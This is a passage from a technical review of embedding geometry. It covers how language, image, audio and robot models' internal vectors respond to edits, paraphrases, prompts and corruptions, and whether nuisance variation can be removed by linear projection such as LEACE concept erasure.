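Richards predicted more holonomy in planes that the model uses to represent meaning. He defined the planes using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal vectors into more interpretable features. But across 390 text passages, planes defined by two active features had 26 per cent less rotation per unit area than planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The overall size of the change round the loop, which includes the rotation itself, accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in this difference. Stretching and shearing alone accounted for about 14 per cent, and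 a more cautious confidence interval for that link included zero. Richards leaves the cause of the difference open.

Part of the 26 per cent difference may come from the formula for the angle, which is half the difference between the off-diagonal entries of T. This formula gives the true angle only if the layer stretches the plane's two directions equally and keeps them perpendicular. If it stretches one direction three times as much as the other, the formula overstates the angle by two-thirds. Converting T to perpendicular coordinates of equal scale would remove this error.

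### Does holonomy rule out linear equivariance?

An embedding can be exactly linearly equivariant and still have nonzero holonomy. Suppose an embedding is a three-dimensional unit vector giving the direction an object points. A given turn of the object multiplies this vector by the same rotation matrix, whatever the starting direction. But the embeddings lie on a sphere, so an arrow tangent to the sphere can come back rotated when it is carried round a loop without twisting.

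A reliably nonzero holonomy would mean that at least one of the factors the loop varies, here brightness and hue, has no shared direction. If both had one, the embedding would be f₀ + a(s)v + b(t)w, which lies in a flat plane and has no holonomy. Projecting out a brightness direction measured at one hue may therefore not remove brightness at another. In the earlier example, projecting out (1, 0, 0) removes brightness at t = 0, but at other hues the embedding still moves by t per unit of brightness. Removing brightness at every hue requires projecting out both the first and the third coordinates.

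One can test linear equivariance by fitting a separate matrix to each step of a closed loop, such as shifting an image right, down, left and up. If the embedding is linearly equivariant, applying the four matrices in order should return every held-out embedding to its starting point. Matrices that leave embeddings unchanged would also pass this test, so each matrix must first predict its own shift accurately. Least-squares fitting can shrink the predicted embeddings, so they may not return to their starting points even if the matrices introduce no rotation.

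## Language models: paraphrases, edits and prompts

Few text operations can be applied to any input at any strength, as a volume control can with audio. An edit adds, removes or replaces whole words, so there is nothing halfway between "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open", and no path between them whose straightness researchers could measure. They can still measure the displacement from the original sentence's embedding to the edited one's, and test whether the same edit produces the same displacement in other sentences.

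The hope that deep embeddings linearise transformations of their inputs comes from word vectors, the embeddings of single words that preceded today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if adding the same offset changed the gender of any word.

### Edits instead of sweeps

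Some researchers have tried substitutes for strength. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) adds either harmless words or negations to a sentence, step by step. The number of additions is an imperfect measure, because short sentences have room for fewer and a second "not" can cancel the first. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) measures how much an AI system has changed a text, for example by counting altered characters, and plots this against the text's position along a direction learned to detect machine writing. That direction is a readout, so the plot doesn't show which way editing moves the embedding.

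The nuisance is also harder to define, because it is usually wording, and someone has to judge which changes of wording preserve the meaning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) gives examples. Changing "Alice is taller than Bob" to "Bob is shorter than Alice" preserves the meaning. Changing "Not every student submitted the assignment" to "No student submitted the assignment" does not. Changing "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" to "I saw the man with a telescope" is borderline, because the new sentence leaves open who had the telescope.

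Comparing reversals of meaning with restatements can confuse the change in meaning with the amount of rewording, because negating a sentence usually takes one extra word, whereas restating it may replace most of its words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared the two kinds of edit for 20 sentences in nine configurations. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases, and the restatement moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. But when both edits shared the same proportion of words with the original, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings respond to negation, but a large change in wording can hide the response.

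Templates give more control over the wording. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) filled slots in three families of templates to make more than 300,000 sentences, then fitted flat, quadratic and cubic surfaces to clouds of similar sentences. The curved surfaces fitted better, but a quadratic surface includes a flat one as a special case, so it always fits the same points at least as well. Testing whether the curvature is real requires sentences left out of the fit. Even real curvature in a cloud would not reveal the shape of a path, because the words that fill a slot have no natural order.

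### Ten edits and a subspace

Dasgupta and colleagues tried to find the directions that respond to meaning but not wording. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around an anchor such as "What is the official language of France?". Each group has 20 paraphrases of the anchor, 10 sentences that change a detail (such as asking about the currency) and 10 that change the subject (such as asking about South American rivers). They used half of each kind to find the directions and kept the other half for testing. As the embedding, they took the vector at the sentence's last token in a given layer of one of nine language models, which had 4 to 16 billion parameters.

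Let pᵢ be the displacement from the anchor to its i-th paraphrase, and cⱼ the displacement to the j-th sentence with a changed meaning. With ten of each, the method computes

P = (1/10) Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ and C = (1/10) Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀPv is the average squared movement along v when the wording changes, and vᵀCv is the average when the meaning changes. The method looks for directions with a high ratio of the second to the first by solving

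Cv = λ(P + εI)v.

The small number ε is needed because, with ten paraphrases, P has no inverse. The columns of U are the 32 directions with the largest λ, converted into perpendicular unit vectors. The "invariant" part of a vector h is UUᵀh, and the "nuisance" part is the rest, h − UUᵀh.

The number 32 does not measure how many dimensions meaning occupies. C is a sum of ten matrices of rank 1, so at most ten values of λ can be nonzero. The remaining 22 directions are perpendicular to all ten changes of meaning, and the software chooses them more or less arbitrarily.

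A large λ isn't evidence of separation either, because random vectors would also give very large values. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten displacements in general position always have some component perpendicular to ten others, and along that component only ε remains in the denominator. The paper reports that λ tends to increase with depth, but if ε is the same in every layer, this could be because vectors are longer in deeper layers.

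Dasgupta and colleagues ran a better test on the held-out sentences. They replaced one part of the anchor's vector with the same part of a donor sentence's vector, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The table gives the range of this change across the nine models as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The last column covers three groups of sentences.

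| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a changed meaning | Donor is from another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.034 to 0.052 | 0.337 to 0.427 | 0.974 to 0.991 |
| Nuisance | 0.118 to 0.149 | 0.109 to 0.138 | 0.014 to 0.105 |

Replacing the invariant part had 8 to 10 times as much effect when the donor had a different meaning as when it was a paraphrase. Part of this difference arises because the method chose a subspace in which changes of meaning move the vector further than paraphrases do. Dividing each effect by how far the vector moved would show whether the model is also more sensitive to these directions.

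Replacing the nuisance part with that of a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part did. Donor sentences with a different meaning had no greater effect than paraphrases. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably still carries some meaning, mixed with wording. This is almost inevitable, because the nuisance part includes everything outside ten informative directions, and so any aspect of meaning that the ten edits didn't change. However, the swaps don't isolate that meaning. A paraphrase that turns a question into an instruction also changes the final punctuation mark, which alone may affect what the model predicts next. It is also hard to explain why a nuisance part from an unrelated sentence usually disturbed the output less than one from a paraphrase.

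Another of the paper's results is doubtful. It reports that the invariant subspace contains all but 1 or 2 per cent of the squared displacement between unrelated groups, while the same number of principal components typically leaves out 30 to 70 per cent. If both methods used the same 21 sentences, this gap is impossible. Those sentences span at most 20 directions around their mean, so 32 principal components cover all of those directions, including the ten informative invariant ones. The other 22 invariant directions, if arbitrary, would contain only about half a per cent of a typical displacement. The two calculations probably used different data or different numbers of dimensions.

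Each anchor has its own subspace, so the study doesn't test whether different sentences share one. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, address that question by modelling a change of meaning as

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ A D(x) α.

The columns of A are directions shared by all sentences. D(x) is a diagonal matrix that makes each direction stronger or weaker depending on the sentence, and α has only a few nonzero entries, which differ from edit to edit. The directions reportedly also work for new sentences and new kinds of paraphrase. If A has far fewer columns than the embedding has dimensions, the model amounts to a shared low-dimensional subspace. D(x) doesn't enlarge that subspace, because it only rescales the directions.

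### Negation as a step on a sphere

Negation is a better candidate for a shared direction, because it has a definite starting point and result. Freenor and Alvarez (2026) model it in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* using RISE (Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation), a method for sentence embeddings of length 1, which lie on a sphere.

Let n be the embedding of a sentence, v the embedding of its negation, and θ the angle between them. RISE describes the change as an arrow that starts at n, touches the sphere without entering it, points towards v and has length θ:

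ξ = θ (v − (n·v)n) / ‖v − (n·v)n‖.

Arrows at different points of the sphere are not directly comparable. RISE therefore uses a rotation R(n) that carries n to a fixed reference point e₁, applies it to the arrow, and averages R(n)ξ over all the training pairs. To predict the negation of a new sentence m, it carries the average arrow p back to m as q = R(m)ᵀp and follows the sphere in that direction:

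predicted embedding = cos‖q‖ m + sin‖q‖ q/‖q‖.

The rotation sounds as though it makes the direction depend heavily on the sentence, but in practice it changes little. If R(m) turns only the plane that contains m and e₁, then

q = p − (m·p)/(1 + m·e₁) × (m + e₁).

When m is nearly perpendicular to p, q is almost the same as p. Most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Even if m has a cosine of 0.1 with p and is perpendicular to e₁, the direction turns by only 8 degrees. The prediction is then close to shrinking every embedding by the same factor and adding the same vector. RISE therefore tests something close to shared-direction linearity, adjusted for the curvature of the sphere. Despite the "rotation" in the paper's title, it does not test whether one rotation matrix works for all sentences.

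Freenor and Alvarez used GPT-4.5 to write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of three changes (negation, making a statement conditional, and making it more polite) in each of seven languages. They embedded the pairs with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and two open models, bge-m3 and mBERT. On held-out pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings averaged 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness, over all combinations of training and test language.

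When they also expressed the scores as multiples of a random baseline, an arrow learned in one language retained 77 to 95 per cent of its advantage when applied to another, with the lowest figure for politeness in mBERT. In another test, they translated arrows from OpenAI's model into the space of bge-m3. The scores were 0.80 to 0.82 for English, around 0.70 to 0.75 for most other languages, and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

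On existing English datasets, RISE scored 0.93 to 0.96 for BLiMP, whose sentence pairs differ in a small point of grammar, but only 0.62 to 0.74 for SICK, whose pairs differ in what they imply. A later comparison in the same paper lists 0.84 for SICK, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar each pair already was. Two sentences that differ by one word may have nearly the same embedding, so predicting no change could also score above 0.9 on BLiMP. If negation turned each embedding by 45 degrees, predicting no change would score 0.71. If each displacement also had a cosine of 0.5 with the average displacement, only a quarter of its squared length would be common to all sentences, but RISE would still score 0.79, the same as its reported average for negation. The cosine between predicted and true displacements would directly measure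 how much of the change the sentences share.

A baseline that averaged the arrows without first rotating them to a common point did about as well as RISE. Both scored 0.97 on BLiMP, and across languages the baseline scored 0.72 to 0.91 and RISE 0.74 to 0.89. This fits the calculation above, in which the rotation hardly matters. Another baseline, a single orthogonal matrix fitted to all the pairs, did best on BLiMP, with 0.99, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.62 across languages.

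One global rotation may be too flexible to transfer, though Freenor and Alvarez say it is too rigid. A rotation in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million free parameters, while RISE learns one vector. Training on at most a thousand pairs can't determine what the rotation does to directions that those sentences don't use, and sentences in another language may well use them.

Transfer between languages is still the strongest evidence in the paper. English negation usually adds the same few words, so a shared displacement within English might reflect the presence of "not" rather than the change in meaning. Japanese and Tamil often negate with a verb ending that shares no letters with "not". If an arrow learned from English also predicts Japanese displacements better than a baseline of no change, the shared direction represents more than the presence of "not".

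The paper's comparison of average directions across languages is less convincing. For negation, the cosines between these averages all exceed 0.95, but the averages include the part of each negated embedding that lies along the original sentence's embedding, and the alignment maps that direction to e₁ in every language. In the 45-degree example, this part alone would produce a cosine of 0.80 between the averages of two languages whose negation arrows were perpendicular.

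Freenor and Alvarez also prove that the order of two small changes hardly matters, and take this as strong support for linear structure. But the same is true of any two smooth operations when the steps are small enough. The theorem also concerns RISE's formula, not the embeddings of real sentences, where order can matter. For example, "if the shop is not open" means something different from "it is not the case that, if the shop is open, ...".

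### From one prompt to another

Changing the prompt can also count as a transformation. The text or image stays fixed while the question about it changes, for instance from "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?". The same change applies to every input, so the fit can use more than a thousand pairs of vectors. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three language models and three models that also take images, using the vector at the last token of the input.

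Of the five nested maps described earlier, the shift added most to R², followed by the step to a general affine map and then rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling of the axes and a small neural network added least. This order was the same for all six types of prompt pair compared. The shift dominated in early layers, while the other contributions mostly grew with depth and peaked in the last layers.

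The shift dominates in the first layers because the last token is often the same for every input, and its vector there contains little information about the particular text. Changing the prompt therefore moves all these similar vectors in similar ways. The change is also very small in these layers, with a squared size of 0.01 to 1 per cent of that of the original vectors, compared with 10 to 100 per cent near the top.

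OPT-2.7B, an older model without instruction training, relied less on a shift in its early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did, and more on rotation and nonlinear changes.

A shift can't reproduce every effect of a prompt. The emotion prompt brings the embeddings of joyful stories closer together, even if their topics differ, and moves them away from those of angry stories. Adding one vector to every embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, and so does a rotation. Scaling each axis separately improved the grouping by emotion somewhat, and an affine map improved it much more.

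To test how the fitted maps affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the last token's vector in one layer with the vector that a map predicted. In one example, the model LLaVA-OneVision was given a photograph and the question "What is the capital of France?", and the maps had to convert its state to the one for "How many people are in this image?". Unmodified, the model answered "Paris". After a shift, which adds the same displacement to every vector, it answered "two" for each of the example photographs. After a rotation with uniform scaling, its answers for five of seven photographs matched those produced by the actual vector for the counting question. The shift was enough to make the model answer with a number, but getting the right number required a map that moved different vectors differently.

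The neural network's small contribution is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems. The network passes each vector through 512 hidden units, while Llama 3's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so it can't reproduce every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that its score is only a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain. The affine map's score is probably also too low, because each fit had fewer examples than the vectors had dimensions.

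They also tested whether the maps depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In Llama 3, maps fitted to a reworded emotion prompt predicted the vectors for the original prompt almost as well as maps fitted to the original did, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was true mainly of deeper layers. Changing the inputs had a larger effect. When they fitted maps to emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the average displacement explained much less in the deeper layers. Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. So even the average displacement depends partly on the texts used to measure it.

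### What text shares with sound and images

The R² of a shift is essentially the share of the displacements' squared length that all inputs have in common, so it is roughly comparable with the alignment scores for video. There, the common part was at least two-thirds for darkening and 39 per cent for recolouring objects. For the displacements that context produces in four language models, the angles given earlier imply a common part of about 40 to 60 per cent. Deng and colleagues didn't publish equivalent figures for audio effects. In both text and video, inputs often share a substantial direction of movement, but the part that depends on the input is also too large to ignore.

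The shared direction has different origins in the two cases. For darkening, as for gain, it is already in the network's input. A word like "not" is also the same token in every sentence, but its effect on meaning depends on what it negates. The part that inputs share may need only a few directions. For some local edits to images, Krey and colleagues got better reconstructions after discarding the weaker components of their shared matrix.

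Paraphrasing differs from all of these because it has no direction. If one sentence paraphrases another, the reverse is also true, and the two displacements are exact opposites. The average displacement is therefore zero over pairs in random order. *LAG-XAI* (2026) fits an affine map from sentences to their paraphrases and interprets its constant term as a change of tone or theme. But for pairs in random order, this term equals (I − M) times the average embedding, where M is the map's matrix, and this is generally not zero even if the tone never changes.

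A matrix can represent mirroring an image, which is also its own reverse, because every image has exactly one mirror image. But a sentence has many paraphrases, and its embedding doesn't determine which one a writer will choose, so even a perfect map could predict only their average. Someone who wants to ignore wording therefore can't undo a paraphrase with an inverse matrix, and must use an embedding that barely responds to wording or find a subspace to project out.

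## Removing nuisance variation by linear projection

Suppose a nuisance moves every embedding along a unit vector v. Replacing each embedding x with x − (v·x)v removes this movement, whatever its strength. But the projection also removes everything else that varies along v, including part of the signal unless the signal is perpendicular to v.

### Costs and benefits

Let two classes differ along a unit vector u, at an angle φ to v. After the projection, u − (cos φ)v remains of u, and its squared length is

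1 − cos²φ = sin²φ.

The projection keeps three-quarters of the signal's variance when the angle φ between u and v is 60 degrees, and a quarter when it is 30 degrees. If noise is equally strong in all directions, the distance between the classes relative to the noise is multiplied by sin φ, so it halves at 30 degrees. Stretching the remaining signal back to its original length wouldn't help, because the noise would stretch with it. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, φ must be measured in coordinates where the noise is equally strong in all directions.

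Projecting out a whole subspace U removes a share of the signal's squared length equal to the squared length of the part of u that lies in U. For a random subspace of k dimensions out of d, this share is k/d on average, so removing 10 random directions out of 512 removes about 2 per cent. Removing 100 removes about 20 per cent, which is still less than the 25 per cent loss from removing one direction at 60 degrees to the signal. The loss therefore depends on the subspace's overlap with the signal as well as its dimension, and real nuisance subspaces tend to overlap more than random ones, as the appearance changes in the video encoder V-JEPA2-G did.

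The benefit depends on overlap too, because projection gains nothing if the classifier's weights are already perpendicular to v. Suppose instead that a classifier trained on clean inputs has weights u, with a threshold halfway between two classes that lie a distance D apart. A nuisance that moves embeddings a distance a along v pushes one class towards the threshold by a cos φ. Projection prevents this, but it also reduces that class's distance from the threshold, relative to the noise, from D/2 to (D/2) sin φ. It therefore helps that class only if

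a cos φ > (D/2)(1 − sin φ).

The displacement has to exceed 29 per cent of the distance between the classes at 30 degrees, but only 13 per cent at 60 degrees.

Projection has less to offer if the training data already contain the nuisance in both classes. If it adds variance τ² along v to noise of variance σ² in every direction, the best linear classifier keeps a share

1 − cos²φ · τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the squared separation it would have without the nuisance. This is never less than the sin²φ that projection leaves, so with enough varied training data, projection can't beat ordinary training. It is useful when the training data lack the nuisance, or when there are too few examples for the classifier to learn to discount it.

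### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which guarantees a limit on what a linear classifier can still detect about a concept, meaning a label such as "clean" or "altered". Embeddings linearly guard the label if no linear predictor of it does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. *LEACE* proves that this is true exactly when the average embedding is the same for every label.

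One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average embedding, no linear predictor beats a constant. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average embedding, so this average is the same for every group. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output in a group with that average can't increase the loss. The outputs are then all the same constant, so that constant does at least as well as the predictor.

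For two groups whose average embeddings differ by a vector m, an orthogonal projection along m is enough to satisfy this condition. LEACE satisfies it with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·m)] m, where w = Σ⁻¹m.

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the embeddings. The vector w is the best linear readout of the group, and m is the average displacement. LEACE uses the readout to estimate how much of the nuisance each embedding contains, then subtracts that amount along the displacement.

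In the example from Haufe and colleagues, m is (3, 0) and w is proportional to (1, 2), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (−2x₂, x₂). An orthogonal projection would set the first coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second. The average squared change is 2.67 with LEACE and 3.27 with the orthogonal projection. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either method, because both discard only what lies along m. The choice matters more for a classifier already trained on the original embeddings.

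Matching the averages completely removes a nuisance that displaces every input equally. If the displacement differs between inputs, the part that varies remains, which could be up to 61 per cent of the squared displacement for recoloured objects in V-JEPA2-G. Curvature is less of an obstacle, because LEACE can remove up to P − 1 directions when P strengths of the nuisance are treated as P groups. This eliminates even a curved path if every input follows a copy of the same curve.

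A nonlinear classifier can also use differences that don't affect the averages. If half of one group lies at −1 and half at 1, while the other group lies at 0, the averages match, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes, such as high cheekbones, from the embeddings of four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They then tested classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, while a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new faces.

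Methods that hide a concept from nonlinear predictors have to change the embedding more. Obliviator (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026) computes a large set of nonlinear features and repeatedly removes the directions among them that best predict the concept. *MANCE* (2026) notes that the result may have a different number of dimensions from the original embedding, so existing classifiers may not work on it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses only a projection, and found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

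For someone who only wants a robust classifier, the guarantee is more useful than these results suggest. There is no adversary, and only the user's own classifier uses the embeddings. If that classifier is linear, the linear guardedness guarantee applies to it.

### When the nuisance tracks the label

Linear guardedness can still be the wrong goal for a linear classifier if the nuisance is correlated with the task label. *LEACE* erased gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between the classifier's accuracy on women and on men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158. Erasure had made the average embedding the same for women and men overall, but not within each profession.

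He and colleagues studied this problem with 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

Any useful score for a collapsed lung will therefore be higher on average in images with a tube. Erasure makes the two averages equal. Suppose a collapsed lung raises the score by d in both groups. The scores of patients with tubes must then fall by (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d relative to the others to cancel the difference in averages. As a result, a patient with both a tube and a collapsed lung scores only 0.23d above a patient with neither.

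TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the averages separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs.

| Measure | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same, only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
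| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Some of the linear classifier's original accuracy came from using the tube as a clue, and losing that part is desirable. But LEACE also reduced accuracy on images without tubes, so it removed genuine evidence of the disease too. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss and hid the tube just as well among patients with the same diagnosis.

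The angle φ explains this. The difference between the average embeddings with and without a tube includes both the tube's effect and part of the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. The more strongly tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, the more the estimated nuisance direction tilts towards the signal. In tests by He and colleagues on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the part of the AUC loss that this theory predicts averaged 0.011 to 0.014 across all pairs and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third.

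Parameter sweeps don't have this problem because every input appears at every strength, which makes the nuisance independent of the label. Subtracting the clean embedding cancels the content.

### Projecting out audio effects

The audio sweeps of Deng and colleagues met this condition, yet projection did little for their instrument classifiers. They tried five ways to choose the directions to remove:

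- the pooled CCA readout of the effect's strength
- the leading directions among the per-recording CCA readouts, down to a singular value of 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the largest
- one principal component of the displacements, with either the largest variance or the largest variance relative to that of the clean embeddings
- the average displacement
- the direction that best separates clean from altered recordings according to linear discriminant analysis (LDA)

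For each instrument, they trained a logistic regression classifier on clean recordings and tested it on recordings altered at one particular strength. They then trained on the altered recordings and tested on the clean ones. Stronger effects usually reduced the AUC more, with or without projection. Removing the average displacement often raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.01, but sometimes lowered it by as much, and in many cases made no difference. Removing the largest principal component or the per-recording readouts changed the AUC by similar amounts, but lowered it more often. Removing the pooled readout or the LDA direction had almost no effect.

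The last result is unsurprising because both of those directions are readouts, and projecting out a readout can leave most of the displacement in place. The average displacement is the right direction to project out when the shift is shared. It is also the difference between the average clean and average altered embeddings, so removing it already gives linear guardedness on the data used to estimate it. Using LEACE instead would therefore probably not have changed the results much.

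Using AUC is a bigger limitation. All the recordings in a test set had the same effect at the same strength. If the effect added the same vector to every embedding, it would add the same number to every score and leave their ranking unchanged, so the AUC would not fall even if the shift pushed every score to the same side of the threshold. The experiment therefore can't detect damage from a constant shift, which is the kind that projection repairs best.

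The losses that Deng and colleagues measured must come from displacement that differs between recordings, and removing a few directions did not eliminate it. This fits their conclusion that the displacements are not low-dimensional, but it doesn't show how large the displacement shared across recordings is. Measuring accuracy at a fixed threshold, or mixing several transformation strengths in one test set, would show whether projection helps with the shared part.

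### Blood cells and the signal subspace

Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, measured accuracy instead, and found a case where projection helped substantially. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight types, some with an extra penalty meant to keep nuisance variation away from the signal. They then tested the networks on images with 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five severities.

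Let Z hold the embeddings of a batch of N images, one per row, and let Y hold their labels, with a one in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is

Tr(Φᵀ(Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ)Φ), where Φ = ZᵀY/N, Ψ = ZᵀZ/N and Ω = YᵀY/N.

Each column of Φ is the average embedding μ_c of one class, multiplied by that class's share p_c of the batch. The expression in brackets is the covariance matrix S of the embeddings within classes. The penalty therefore equals

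Σ p_c² μ_cᵀ S μ_c, summed over the classes c.

It is large when images of the same class vary along the directions of the class averages. Variation in other directions does not increase it. The formula contains no information about corruptions, and the training images were augmented only with ordinary flips, rotations and crops.

Kirti and Zylberberg subtracted the embedding of each clean test image from those of its corrupted versions and computed the singular value decomposition of all these displacements. In the ordinary networks, 11 of the 512 components held 90 per cent of the variance, so projection could remove most of it by deleting few dimensions. However, 61 per cent of the variance lay in the signal subspace, the span of the eight class averages. A random eight-dimensional subspace would contain 1.6 per cent. Projecting out the leading corruption directions made these networks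 less accurate, and removing more directions lowered accuracy further.

With the penalty, the corruption variance spread over 33 components instead of 11, and the share in the signal subspace fell to 16.3 per cent. Removing ten directions estimated from separate validation images raised accuracy on corrupted test images from 60.9 to 69.3 per cent. Removing more than ten gradually reduced the gain. Projection could therefore remove the nuisance variation only with the penalty, even though the variation then had three times as many dimensions.

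Before any projection, the penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 57.9 to 61.0 per cent, and lowered it on clean images from 97.8 to 97.4 per cent. A second penalty, which made the class averages perpendicular to one another, had little effect on the overlap (57.9 per cent) and didn't improve accuracy.

Kirti and Zylberberg's explanation of the benefit, that the penalty moves corruption into directions the classifier can ignore, can't be complete. The final classifier is linear and they did not retrain it after projection, so if its weights were perpendicular to the ten removed directions, removing them would not have changed any predictions. The gain of 8.4 points must come from removing corruption that was still affecting the classifier's predictions. Some of that corruption may be the 16.3 per cent left in the signal subspace. The weights may also extend outside that subspace,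 since a good readout uses other directions to cancel noise. Measuring how much the removed directions overlap with the weights would settle this.

Directions estimated from the test images raised accuracy to 76.4 per cent. Kirti and Zylberberg attribute most of the difference from 69.3 per cent to overfitting, but ten directions estimated from thousands of images should hardly overfit. The higher figure comes from an analysis that treats each kind of corruption separately, so it may instead reflect a different subspace for each one. Kirti and Zylberberg report that the subspaces are largely specific to the corruption, which would make a single projection for all 11 less effective. A user who doesn't know which corruption an image has would also need to apply the projection to clean images, where it can only remove information.

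The evidence comes from small networks of one architecture, with three training runs per condition and no significance tests. The projection analysis covered only the blood-cell networks. Foundation models are much larger and are trained on far more varied data, often without the class labels that this penalty requires.

### Changing the angle between two subspaces

In Kirti and Zylberberg's experiment, the penalty changed the whole network, not just the overlap. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, isolated the angle by editing the embeddings of 12 frozen image networks. Their images contained up to 30 black and white dots. They found a one- or two-dimensional subspace that responded to the number of dots and another that responded to the proportion of white dots.

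Cho and colleagues then smoothly deformed the embeddings to change the smallest angle between the subspaces by up to 15 degrees in either direction. After each deformation, they trained new linear decoders for the two quantities, removed the subspace of one quantity, and measured how much the error for the other increased. Widening the angle made this increase smaller and narrowing it made it larger, as the sin²φ formula would suggest. They used a random subspace of the same size as a control.

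Removing even a tiny subspace can make a decoder much less accurate. In an unedited ResNet-50, removing the two-dimensional proportion subspace from a 2,048-dimensional embedding raised the average error in the decoded number of dots from 1.52 to 2.69. The decoder was kept fixed, and retraining it might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Changing the angle had little effect on the decoders' accuracy before the removal. A retrained linear decoder can compensate for most changes of coordinates, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the angle. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a nuisance can be projected out safely. The averages come from one trained copy of each network, and number and proportion are properties of the picture, not nuisances like blur.

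Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, looked for a similar relationship in robot control. World action models are robot controllers built on image or video generators. Chun and colleagues took 40 clean scenes from a simulator and changed the camera angle, background, lighting or sensor noise. For a displacement d, they defined nuisance orthogonality as

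1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²,

where P projects onto the 39 dimensions in which the clean scenes differ from one another. They measured it in nine generators before any robot training, then compared it with how often the finished controllers completed their tasks under the same kinds of change.

| Generator | Nuisance orthogonality | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.594 | 46.5 |
| FlashMotion | 0.645 | 64.0 |
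| FLUX.2, without pretraining | 0.724 | 63.9 |
| SANA-Video | 0.742 | 75.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.746 | 77.3 |
| MAGI-1 | 0.750 | 76.2 |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.772 | 72.9 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.786 | 77.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.799 | 89.0 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.91, or 0.80 without Wan2.2. For changes in lighting alone, the correlation is only 0.48. The comparison covers just nine generators, which also differ in architecture, training data and controller design, so orthogonality may not be what made the controllers robust. Chun and colleagues describe their results as observational. The 39 dimensions also contain every difference between the clean scenes, including those that don't matter for the task. A larger set of scenes would span more dimensions and lower the scores.

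Their analysis of training suggests that a controller can become robust without removing the nuisance. When they turned FLUX.2 into a controller, the variance between clean scenes grew 13.4-fold, while the squared displacements caused by visual changes grew less than threefold, so the nuisance grew but became smaller relative to the signal. In the less robust controller based on Wan2.2, the variance between scenes grew 4.4-fold, and the displacements grew 5.6-fold within the 39 dimensions and 3.2-fold outside them.

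### Which dataset did a recording come from?

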